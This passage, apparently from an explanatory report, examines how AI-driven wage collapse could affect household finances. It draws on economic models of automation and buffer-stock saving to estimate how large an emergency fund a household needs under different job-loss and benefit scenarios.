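The household in the earlier examples spends $60,000 a year. With no other income, it would need:

| How long the money must last | 2% real return | 4% real return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $539,000 | $487,000 |
| 30 years | $1.34 million | $1.04 million |
| Indefinitely | $3 million | $1.5 million |

A fund that covers six months of spending is $30,000. Covering the same rate of spending for ten years takes 18 times as much at a 2% return, and covering it indefinitely takes 50 times as much at a 4% return. Even these amounts may not be enough, because they assume a steady return. A household that has to sell shares after a crash has fewer left when prices recover.

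Most households cannot save such sums from wages. The example household can save $1,000 a month, enough to build a six-month fund in two and a half years. At that rate, it would need 32 years to reach $539,000 with a 2% return, and 46 years to reach $1.5 million with a 4% return. Many households save far less, and only about half of working-age Americans have three months of spending saved.

Drastic cuts would help, but few families could keep them up. Suppose the household knew that its pay would stop in ten years and wanted to live equally well for the ten years before and after. At a 2% return, it would have to cut its spending immediately from $5,000 a month to about $3,300 and save 45% of its take-home pay. To make the money last indefinitely at a 4% return, it would have to live on about $1,950 a month.

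### Why wages might rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how pay would change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In the model, people can do any task, machines can do only those below a rising threshold, and the economy needs every task done.

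While machines can do few tasks, workers are the bottleneck. Automating a task frees them to concentrate on the others, which raises both output and wages. But as the remaining tasks run out, workers crowd into them and an extra worker adds less. Labour stops being scarcer than capital when the automated share of tasks reaches:

**threshold = (capital ÷ labour) ÷ (1 + capital ÷ labour)**

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is reached when 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%, are automated. Past that point, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast investment adds capital compared with how fast tasks are automated.

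Wages can keep rising until late in the process of automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, they climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Workers who judged their risk by recent raises would therefore feel safest just before their pay fell.

They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
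| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some remain hard to automate | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The most important assumption is whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, perhaps because the brain has limited computing power, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no limit, the outcome depends on how fast machines take over tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks always need people.

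Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh added an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fell even in the business-as-usual scenario, after peaking in about ten years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that such shortages could push wages below what a person needs to survive. But society could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

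The model's parameter values imply that wages in a collapse drop by about 64% from their starting level, which would cut the example household's take-home pay from $6,000 a month to about $2,100. The household would then be short by about $34,000 a year, compared with $60,000 if it had no pay. If low wages lasted six years, roughly as in the bout-of-automation scenario, it would need about $192,000 in savings, assuming a 2% return.

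That calculation holds only if the earner has a job at the lower wage. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that total labour income can shrink because there are fewer jobs, even as average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay would then be a poor guide to the risk, and people without a job would have to cover the whole $60,000.

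### Returns on savings when wages fall

The automation that lowers wages would probably also raise the return on savings (r), because machines that need no workers don't become less useful as more are built. Korinek and Suh's parameter values imply that capital earns about 6% a year after depreciation at the start and 40% after full automation. At those rates, the savings needed to provide $60,000 a year indefinitely would fall from $1 million to $150,000.

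Even a modest amount of capital could therefore be very valuable. If the example household saved $1,000 a month for ten years at a 2% return, it would have about $131,000. That would produce $5,300 a year at a 4% return but $52,600 at 40%, almost enough to live on.

Planning on a 40% return would be unwise. When Korinek and Suh include a scarce resource in their model, the return eventually settles at about 4%, and much of the gain goes to whoever owns that resource, such as land or minerals. A household with ordinary investments could then face both low wages and low returns.

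Machines may also lose value quickly. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that the rapid progress letting AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. If a machine earns 40% of its price in a year but loses 35% of its value, its owner's return is 5%.

Albrecht was replying to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would eventually send nearly all income to the owners of capital. Albrecht thinks this would happen only if people had no advantage in any task, or if capital kept growing forever without its return falling too low to attract savers. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income could rise from the historical 30% or 40% to 70% and then stop. Workers would not necessarily be poorer, because if their share halved while the economy doubled, their total pay would be unchanged.

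Who owns the machines may matter as much as how much income the machines produce. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that save while facing uncertain job prospects. In the model, automation lowers households' total consumption when ownership is concentrated, old equipment becomes obsolete quickly and workers struggle to move into skilled jobs. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger, ownership is broader and less equipment becomes obsolete. A rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two cases.

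### Should workers buy capital while they still have wages?

Some people in the AI industry believe there is "a limited window of time to build wealth" before machines replace human labour, after which people would be stuck in their current class. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, reports this belief but says most economists and AI experts do not expect this to happen.

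Trammell and Patel make the economic case for the belief. Today, extra machines make workers more valuable, which raises wages and limits inequality. If machines could run without workers, this effect would stop, and the wealth gap between the people who were richest at the transition and everyone else could keep growing.

Many people would start with nothing. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% own no shares. Poorer households that do have wealth often hold much of it in their homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to benefit little from automation. Much of the growth could also come from private companies that ordinary savers cannot invest in. Such companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

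If everyone tried to get ahead by saving, the effort could cancel itself out. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled households that expect AI to take over all human work and believe that richer people will control more of the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives:

**household's share of AI labour ∝ (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ**

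Every household gets the same share of AI labour if λ is 0, and a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more AI labour if λ is 1. When λ is 1, households initially save about 80% of all output, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% if households weren't competing for AI labour. Because they all save more, they give up years of spending and nobody's share grows.

Maresca acknowledges that the 80% is extreme. The households in the model also all start with the same wealth, so it cannot show how a poor one would fare, though the formula suggests it would do badly. A household with a tenth of the average wealth would get a tenth of the average share if λ is 1, and a hundredth or less if λ is 2. Doubling a small fund would barely change the household's position.

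Without the competition in the model, people who expect AI to make them richer without taking their income save less instead of more, and even run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. The case for extra saving therefore depends on who will control the AI, which nobody knows yet.

### Shares as insurance against lost wages

Someone worried about AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit from it. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) examines how well this would work. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, set the specifications for the paper and had AI agents write most of it. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it, so their consumption falls by 25%. The advance also more than triples dividends from AI companies.

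AI shares are incomplete insurance because the public cannot buy stakes in private AI companies. They are also expensive, costing twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares if the yearly chance of such an advance is 1%. For the example household, a 25% fall in consumption is $15,000 a year. To replace that with extra dividends alone, the household would need about $181,000 of AI shares, or 15 years of saving at its usual rate, not counting investment returns.

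AI shares would not pay out if AI disappointed. In a column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the economist Allison Schrager describes a future in which AI is useful but does little for productivity at first, the data centres lose money, and the stock market falls and takes years to recover. Jobs could disappear in the same slump. A $539,000 portfolio that fell by 40% and did not recover would cover less than six years of the household's spending instead of ten.

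Shares could lose value even if AI succeeded. Trammell and Patel expect dividends to rise but note that share prices may fall. One reason is that higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $74 at an interest rate of 3% but only $39 at 10%. A fall in share prices would hurt a laid-off worker who had to sell shares to pay the rent, though it might not matter to someone who could live on dividends.

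### New work, cheaper goods and public transfers

People who see less need for private savings often expect new jobs to replace the old ones. There is some historical support for this, since young women found other work after telephone exchanges converted to dial. But Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. For example, writing instructions for an AI system is a new job made up of planning, reading and judging results, which people already did in earlier jobs. If machines can do those tasks, they can do the new job too.

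Elon Musk expects AI to produce so much that savings become pointless. On a podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). By July, he was predicting that money would be irrelevant by 2036.

Cheaper goods would reduce the savings a household needs. If AI halved the cost of everything the household buys, it would need $750,000 instead of $1.5 million to support itself indefinitely at a 4% return. That is still far more than most people can save, and prices would probably not fall evenly. Land is scarce however productive machines become, so housing in popular places could stay expensive.

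Free or very cheap goods would also have to reach people who have no wages. Government transfers could ensure this and, judging by Chen's model, could be affordable. In an extreme case, the economy grows tenfold but households' share falls so far that their consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave households with 3.5 times what they had before, even if the government wasted 27% of the money.

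A government that could support people without paid work might still choose not to. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that society has less incentive to look after people when it no longer needs their work. But private wealth may not be safe either, because a government that ignored its citizens' needs might also ignore their property rights. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that if AI does make people economically useless, neither property nor AI shares will protect anyone, including billionaires.

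Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes a related argument against racing to get rich. It argues that AI will probably lead to either annihilation or unlimited abundance, and that private wealth would decide how people live in only a few of the possibilities in between. The essay gives no probabilities, and it leaves out slower, more ordinary outcomes such as the bout-of-automation scenario, in which wages collapse for several years and then recover. A household with savings would be much better off in that scenario.

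### The cost of guessing wrong

Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they otherwise would. Someone who would otherwise save $1,000 a month and puts the chance at 60% would save $600.

The rule makes sense if savings would be useless after AI arrives, but Trammell and Patel expect capital to become the main source of income. The rule also leaves people short if the technology never comes, since they would reach retirement with 60% of what they had planned for. Schrager makes a similar objection to Musk, arguing that if AI disappoints, tax revenue will be lower and governments will struggle to pay promised benefits, so people will need their own savings.

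Preparing for a collapse that never happens also has drawbacks. The household that cut its spending to $3,300 a month would give up about $20,000 of spending a year for a decade. It would end the decade with about $355,000, which could pay for much of its retirement, but it might have gone without training that would have protected the earner's pay. If the household instead expected abundance and stopped saving $1,000 a month, it could spend an extra $12,000 a year. If the abundance never came, it would be about $131,000 poorer after ten years and have ten fewer years in which to save.

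## How many months of savings to hold

Few households could save enough to replace a wage permanently, but many could build a fund that covers one period of unemployment. How much they need depends on how long the job search might last, how far their monthly spending would exceed their remaining income, and how much risk they will accept. Economists have a theory of how much a careful household would hold, and financial advisers have rules of thumb, but neither starts from how long displaced workers take to find a job, so households have to estimate that themselves.

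### Impatience and income risk

Most people would rather spend a dollar now than later. Those who expect raises have another reason to spend now, because they expect to have more money later. If their income were certain, they would hold no savings and would borrow if they could.

Uncertain income gives households a reason to save, as the economist Hayne Leland explained in *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968). An extra dollar is worth more to a household that is spending little, and its value rises faster and faster as spending falls. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is 1 when a household spends $5,000 a month, and doubles whenever spending halves. If the household might spend either $3,000 or $7,000 next month, with equal chances, the dollar will be worth 1.67 in the bad case and 0.71 in the good one, for an average of 1.19. Expected spending is still $5,000, but the uncertainty has made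 a dollar saved for next month worth 19% more.

Carroll (2001), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, combines impatience with the motive to save for a bad year. That motive grows stronger as wealth falls, because a poorer household has less to draw on. The household's target is the level of wealth at which the motive to save exactly offsets impatience. The household spends more than its income when its wealth is above the target and saves when its wealth is below it. Economists call this buffer-stock saving.

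A target exists only if people are impatient enough. Carroll's condition is:

**(R × β)^(1/ρ) < G**

R is 1 plus the interest rate, β is the weight people give to next year's enjoyment compared with this year's, ρ is their aversion to risk, and G is 1 plus the yearly growth of their pay. Carroll set R at 1.04, β at 0.96 and ρ at 2. Someone with a ρ of 2 would accept a guaranteed $66,666 instead of a coin toss between $50,000 and $100,000. With these values, the left side of the condition is 0.9992, so a person whose pay grows 3% a year meets it easily and a person with flat pay barely meets it. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) gives stricter conditions that guarantee a savings target exists for one person or for a whole population.

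Carroll then simulated how much wealth such people would hold on average:

| Assumptions | Average wealth, in months of income |
|---|---|
| Pay grows 3% a year; 0.5% yearly chance of no income | 5.2 |
| The same, but pay grows 2% | 6.2 |
| The same, but pay does not grow | 27 |
| Pay grows 3%; 5% yearly chance that income halves; no borrowing | 3.4 |
| The same, but people can borrow 30% of a year's income at 4% | About zero |
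| The same, but borrowing costs 15% | 1.3 |

The household in the earlier examples takes home $6,000 a month and spends $5,000. The first row implies a fund of about $31,000, or six months of its spending. If a safety net replaces half its income, the target drops to about $20,000.

The amount to hold depends heavily on expected pay growth. By this logic, a worker who thinks AI will end their raises should hold over two years' income instead of five months'. The exact figure is unreliable because a person with flat pay barely meets the condition, so slightly more or less patience would change the figure a lot. Much of the extra wealth is also ordinary saving by people who no longer expect to be richer later.

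In this model a bad year ends and pay returns to normal. Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, went to the opposite extreme, where anyone who loses a job never works again and gets no benefits. In its simplest version, with the interest rate equal to the rate at which people discount the future, their formula becomes:

**target savings, in years of pay ≈ 1 ÷ (g × (1 + d ÷ p))**

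Here g is the yearly growth of pay while the job lasts, d is the discount rate and p is the yearly chance of losing work permanently. If g is 3% and d is 4%, the target is 3.7 years' pay when p is 0.5% and 6.7 years' pay when p is 1%. Most displaced workers fall between the two models, because they find another job but often at lower pay.

Evidence that people behave this way is mixed. JPMorganChase reports that its customers keep fairly stable cash targets, spending more after a windfall and cutting back after a large bill until their balance returns to its earlier level. But households might do this out of habit, with targets that have little to do with their risk. Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri used Italian surveys from 2002 and 2004 that asked people how much wealth they held as a precaution. The answers did not fit the buffer-stock model, even in the groups most likely to follow it,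 and young households seemed less impatient than the model requires. The theory is therefore more useful for showing what should raise or lower a fund than for setting its size.

### Rules of thumb, from three months to a year

Advice to save three months of expenses is decades old. *Emergency Savings the “Centsible” Way*, a 1992 article in *Ensign*, a magazine of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, made three months the first goal and suggested continuing to six, nine or even twelve. Federal Reserve Education's *When the Unexpected Happens, Be Ready with an Emergency Fund* still teaches three to six months.

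Some advisers choose within that range by counting earners. Chatzky (2019), in *New Research*, recommends three months for a couple with two incomes and six for a household with one. Financial Planner Program's *Appropriate Emergency Fund*, a guide for trainee planners, makes a similar split but counts the second income only if it is large enough to matter. By that rule, a couple in which one partner earns $60,000 and the other $10,000 should hold six months.

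The television adviser Suze Orman is the best-known advocate of holding more. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is your emergency fund costing you money?* says she earlier advised eight months because an average period of unemployment lasted about 32 weeks. By April 2025 she was advising 8 to 12 months, according to a podcast that Smith (2026) quotes in *The Suze Orman Emergency Fund Rule Most Americans Would Fail*.

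The 32-week figure was probably the official average for people still unemployed, which overstates how long a newly laid-off person can expect to search. Eight months of savings may still be sensible, because an emergency fund has to cover searches that are much longer than average. Smith adds that a medical bill or car repair can come up during the search.

The Incidental Economist, a blog on economics and health policy, calls such rules "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and notes that some advisers raise the figure to a year's salary when unemployment is high. Chatzky's column, by contrast, reported research in which a six-week cushion seemed to be enough. That might cover a broken boiler, but most people who permanently lose a job are still looking for work after six weeks.

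Households aim low for emergency savings. In a 2016 American survey, only 28% of people named an amount that would cover at least three months of their spending, according to Alpha Architect's *Overconfidence May Lead to Poor Emergency Planning*. Relative to their spending, people who overrated their financial knowledge named amounts about 21% lower than knowledgeable people did.

Chang, Hanna and Fan (1997) argued in *Emergency Fund Levels* that many households with less than the recommended level of savings may be acting rationally. In surveys from 1983 to 1986, they found that households with reason to expect a fall in income were more likely to hold an adequate fund. But *Emergency funds and alternative forms of saving*, which used a 1998 survey, found that the size of a household's fund depended more on its ability to save than on its need. A worker in a shrinking occupation may therefore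 know they need a larger fund but be unable to save it.

### The chance that a search outlasts the fund

If a constant share h of jobless people find work each month, the chance that a spell lasts longer than T months is:

**chance = (1 − h)^T**

A household can choose the chance it will accept and solve for T:

**T = log(accepted chance) ÷ log(1 − h)**

| Job-finding rate per month | Months for a 20% chance | Months for a 10% chance | Months for a 5% chance |
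|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| 25% | 5.6 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 15% | 9.9 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| 10% | 15.3 | 21.9 | 28.4 |

If an unemployed worker has a 25% chance of finding a job each month, roughly the American average in early 2026, a household that accepts a 10% risk of running out of money needs eight months of savings. If the monthly chance is 15%, the household needs about 14 months of savings for the same risk.

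The monthly chance of finding a job usually falls as a search goes on, which makes long spells of unemployment more common. Suppose it is 25% for six months and then drops to 14.3%, the recent figure for Americans unemployed for more than half a year. The chance of still being unemployed then takes 9.7 months to fall to 10%, instead of eight, and 14.2 months to fall to 5%, instead of 10.4. The job-finding rate after six months matters more to households that want a lower risk of running out of savings before they find work.

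People who permanently lose a job do worse than the average unemployed person. By the earlier rough estimates, they need about 12 months of savings to have only a 10% chance of still being unemployed when the money runs out. Goldman's estimate for workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs would add 10 percentage points to the share still unemployed after a year, which would raise the savings needed to more than 16 months. Both Goldman's estimate and the assumption that everyone who leaves unemployment has found a job are uncertain.

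These chances all apply to someone who has already been laid off. If a worker has a 3% chance of losing the job in a given year, and a 10% chance of then outlasting the fund, the chance of both is 0.3% a year. A worker with a 6% chance of losing the job would need to cut the chance of outlasting the fund to 5% to be equally safe. At a 25% job-finding rate, that takes 2.4 more months of savings. If the job-finding rate falls from 25% to 15%, keeping the chance of outlasting the fund at 10% takes six more months. Workers in exposed occupations should therefore pay more attention to how quickly people like them find new jobs than to how often they lose them.

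It is hard to know which rate to plan for. Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026) reported that the share of unemployed Americans who had been looking for at least six months was the highest since 2021. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that the median duration of unemployment is misleading and expects the job market to keep recovering into at least early 2027. Duration tends to lag behind the rest of the market, as Berger (2026) noted in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (October)*. But someone building a fund now may not need it for years, and may then need it in a recession, so it is safer to plan for a poor job market than for the current one.

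### One household's fund

Suppose a household has one earner, spends $5,000 a month and would receive $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits for six months, which is about the most California pays. While benefits last, the household needs $3,000 a month from savings, so being out of work for three months would use $9,000 and six months would use $18,000. After that it needs the full $5,000 a month, so another six months would use $30,000 more, for a total of $48,000 over the year.

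The new job may also pay too little. If take-home pay is $500 a month below spending, the household needs another $12,000 to get through two years. In full, the calculation is:

**fund = spending × months without work − total benefits − other income − severance + shortfall in the new job**

Each row below makes one change to the first:

| The household's situation | Three-month spell | Six-month spell | Twelve-month spell |
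|---|---|---|---|
| One earner, benefits of $2,000 for six months | $9,000 | $18,000 | $48,000 |
| New job pays $500 a month less than spending for two years | $21,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Severance of $12,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| Partner takes home $2,000 a month | $3,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Health insurance costs an extra $800 a month | $11,400 | $22,800 | $57,600 |
| Household cuts spending by $500 a month | $7,500 | $15,000 | $42,000 |
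| Dutch benefit rates | $1,800 | $4,200 | $9,000 |

Many Americans get health insurance through their employer and have to pay for it themselves after a layoff. The $800 is only an illustration, since the cost depends on age, family size and subsidies. A household can overlook this cost because the premium never appeared in its monthly spending.

A household with severance, a partner's pay and the spending cut needs $6,000 in savings for a twelve-month spell of unemployment. A household with none of these that also has to pay for health insurance and takes a lower-paid new job needs $69,600. Both spent $5,000 a month before the layoff, so a rule based only on months of spending would give them the same target.

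A partner's pay is less dependable if both people work for the same employer or in the same exposed occupation. They could lose their jobs within months of each other, so the household would need at least as much in savings as a single-earner household.

The Dutch row uses the benefit rates in force during the automation study, 75% of previous pay for two months and 70% afterwards. It applies them to take-home pay of $6,000, which assumes that benefits and wages are taxed at the same rate, and leaves out the ceiling on benefits. The gap between benefits and spending is then $500 a month for the first two months and $800 a month afterwards. Covering it for a year would take $9,000, less than two months' spending, if the worker qualified for benefits for that long. Lower pay in the next job would cost the Dutch household $12,000, the same as the American one and more than the savings it would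 use during the year without work.

The table applies the rules of thumb to the same household, which receives the $2,000 benefit and no other help. The last column uses the rough estimates for Americans who permanently lost a job.

| Fund | Money lasts | Still jobless, 25% job-finding rate | Still jobless, 15% rate | Still jobless, permanent job losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of spending ($15,000) | 5.0 months | 24% | 44% | About a third |
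| Six months ($30,000) | 8.4 months | 9% | 26% | 17% |
| Eight months ($40,000) | 10.4 months | 5% | 18% | 13% |
| Twelve months ($60,000) | 14.4 months | 2% | 10% | 7% |

Six months of spending is a reasonable target for this household in a normal job market. Three months of spending might not last through a job search of ordinary length. In a weak market, the household would need a full year of spending to reduce the risk to 10%. In Florida, where benefits total only $3,300, the six-month fund would run out after 6.7 months.

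Each additional month of savings costs at least as much as the one before and is less likely to be needed. Almost everyone who loses a job would spend some of the first $3,000, but only about 12% of permanent job losers would use any of the $5,000 set aside for the twelfth month. By saving $1,000 a month, the household could build up the $18,000 needed for six months without work in a year and a half, but the $48,000 needed for twelve months would take four years. A household with little saved gains most by reaching the six-month amount soon.

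### Sudden and gradual displacement

Advance warning changes how much a worker has to hold today. If the household learns that the job will probably end in three years and saves $600 a month, it will have another $21,600 when the layoff comes. With the $15,000 already in the bank, its savings would last 9.7 months instead of five.

The table gives the fund this household needs to keep the chance of running out at 10%, assuming one earner and $2,000 a month in benefits:

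| Kind of displacement | Months to cover | Fund needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden layoff, 25% job-finding rate | 8 | $28,000, all of it in advance |
| The same, with a search one month longer | 9 | $33,000, all of it in advance |
| Layoff after three years' warning, 25% rate | 8 | $28,000, of which $6,400 in advance |
| Sudden economy-wide shock, 15% rate | 14.2 | $59,000 |
| Sudden economy-wide shock, 10% rate | 21.9 | $97,000 |

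The extra month in the second row is Goldman's estimate for AI-exposed jobs, and it costs $5,000 because benefits have ended by then. The third row applies only if the worker notices the warning and believes it.

Sometimes the job survives but the pay slowly falls behind. A fund helps little in that case, because savings can only spread the adjustment over time. If the household's take-home pay fell 3% a year, it would drop below $5,000 a month after six years. If the household still spent $5,000 a month, a $48,000 fund would cover the difference for about seven more years and then run out, with pay more than $1,000 a month short of spending. Carroll (2001), in *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Permanent Income*, states the underlying rule that spending must eventually adjust in full to any permanent change in income.

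The household would do better to reduce its spending as its pay falls. A 3% cut in the first year is $150 a month, and if the household matched each year's fall in pay with further cuts, it would never have to touch the fund. Retraining could also help by stopping the fall in pay. Studying in the evenings while still employed is much cheaper than studying after a layoff, because wages still cover the rent.

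A sudden shock to the whole economy is the worst case for private savings. If many employers automated the same tasks in the same year, displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs, and everyone's job-finding rate would fall. A drop from 25% to 15% would raise this household's target from $28,000 to $59,000, when the household could no longer add to its savings. If the state extended benefits by three months, the target would fall by $6,000, to $53,000.

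Few people could save enough to prepare for a 10% job-finding rate. The household would need eight years to save $97,000 at $1,000 a month, and the partner's pay, investments and home value might all fall in the same slump.

### What a large fund costs

Money in the bank earns less than most other investments. Smith reports that $40,000 earns about $150 a year at the national average savings rate and $1,200 or more in one of the best accounts. If shares returned 7% a year, the same money would earn $2,800 in shares, so the owner would give up about $2,650 a year by keeping it in an average account and up to $1,600 in one of the best. Switching to a better account is free and recovers a large part of the difference. Moving the fund into shares would recover the rest, but the fund could then shrink in a crash, and Orman advises against doing so.

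Unpaid debt is usually a larger cost. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Stop Saving $1,000 for Emergencies* (2026) describes a household with $8,000 of credit card debt at 24%, which costs $1,920 a year in interest. Keeping $8,000 in a savings account at 3% instead of paying off the card would cost the household a net $1,680 a year. The article recommends saving one month of expenses, then paying off any debt with an interest rate above 6%, then building the fund to three months while starting to invest, and finally to six months to guard against job loss.

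That order suits someone with a secure job. Paying off a card also helps in a layoff, because it removes a monthly payment and reduces the gap. But the money is hard to borrow back if the card company lowers the credit limit. A worker who expects to be laid off within six months could keep the $8,000 in cash and pay about $840 in interest to be sure of having it.

The Incidental Economist's *Are Emergency Funds Rational?* summarises work by Charles Hatcher, who simulated 40 years in the lives of two people, one with an emergency fund and one without. The person with the fund ended up richer only if borrowing was very expensive compared with the extra return on less accessible investments, and if emergencies were fairly frequent, such as one every four years. Hatcher concluded that most people should not hold an emergency fund.

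Most workers lose a job less than once every four years, so by this test job loss would seldom justify a fund. But the test compares wealth at the end of life, which leaves out missed rent and skipped medicine along the way. It also assumes that a person in trouble can borrow, but lenders are wary of people with no wages. That assumption matters because in Carroll's simulations, people who could borrow 30% of a year's income at 4% needed almost no savings.

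Cash also seems to protect people better than the ability to cut spending. JPMorganChase compared low-income households that each had about $1,000 available in a month, counting both cash and income they could divert from optional spending. Nearly 20% of those with the least cash missed a payment in the following year, compared with 7% of those with the most. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they managed money.

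Delaying a useful course until the fund is complete can be the most expensive choice. Suppose a $6,000 course would raise a worker's job-finding rate from 15% to 20%. The savings needed to limit the chance of running out to 10% would fall from 14.2 months to 10.3, reducing the household's target by about $19,000. Many courses help much less, and nobody can be sure of the effect beforehand, but this one would pay for itself even if it raised the rate by only two percentage points.

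### Where insurance does better than saving

A household that relies only on its own savings has to set aside the full cost of a long job search, though it will probably never have one. Insurance spreads that cost across everyone at risk.

Extending the $2,000 monthly benefit from six months to twelve would cost the government about $2,100 per job loser. By the rough estimates for permanent job losers, most leave unemployment within six months, so the average person who loses a job spends about one month of the second half-year unemployed. If 3% of workers lost their jobs each year, the extension would cost about $63 per worker a year. Each household would have to save $12,000 to give itself the same protection. Longer benefits also lengthen job searches, but even if the cost doubled, the insurance would be far cheaper than every household saving separately.

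Private companies rarely sell insurance against job loss. Carroll and Toche note that an insurer cannot make a policyholder work, since American law forbids even indentured servitude. They give more weight to the problem Hendren described, that the people most eager to buy the insurance already expect to be laid off. A compulsory public scheme avoids that problem because low-risk workers cannot opt out. A government can also borrow when claims surge in a recession, while a private insurer might fail.

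Savings are still better for smaller and more certain costs. They cover living expenses in the two or three weeks before the first benefit arrives, and they replace pay lost to a cut in hours too small to qualify for benefits. They also protect freelancers and new graduates, who often cannot claim benefits. If the layoff never comes, the household still has the money.
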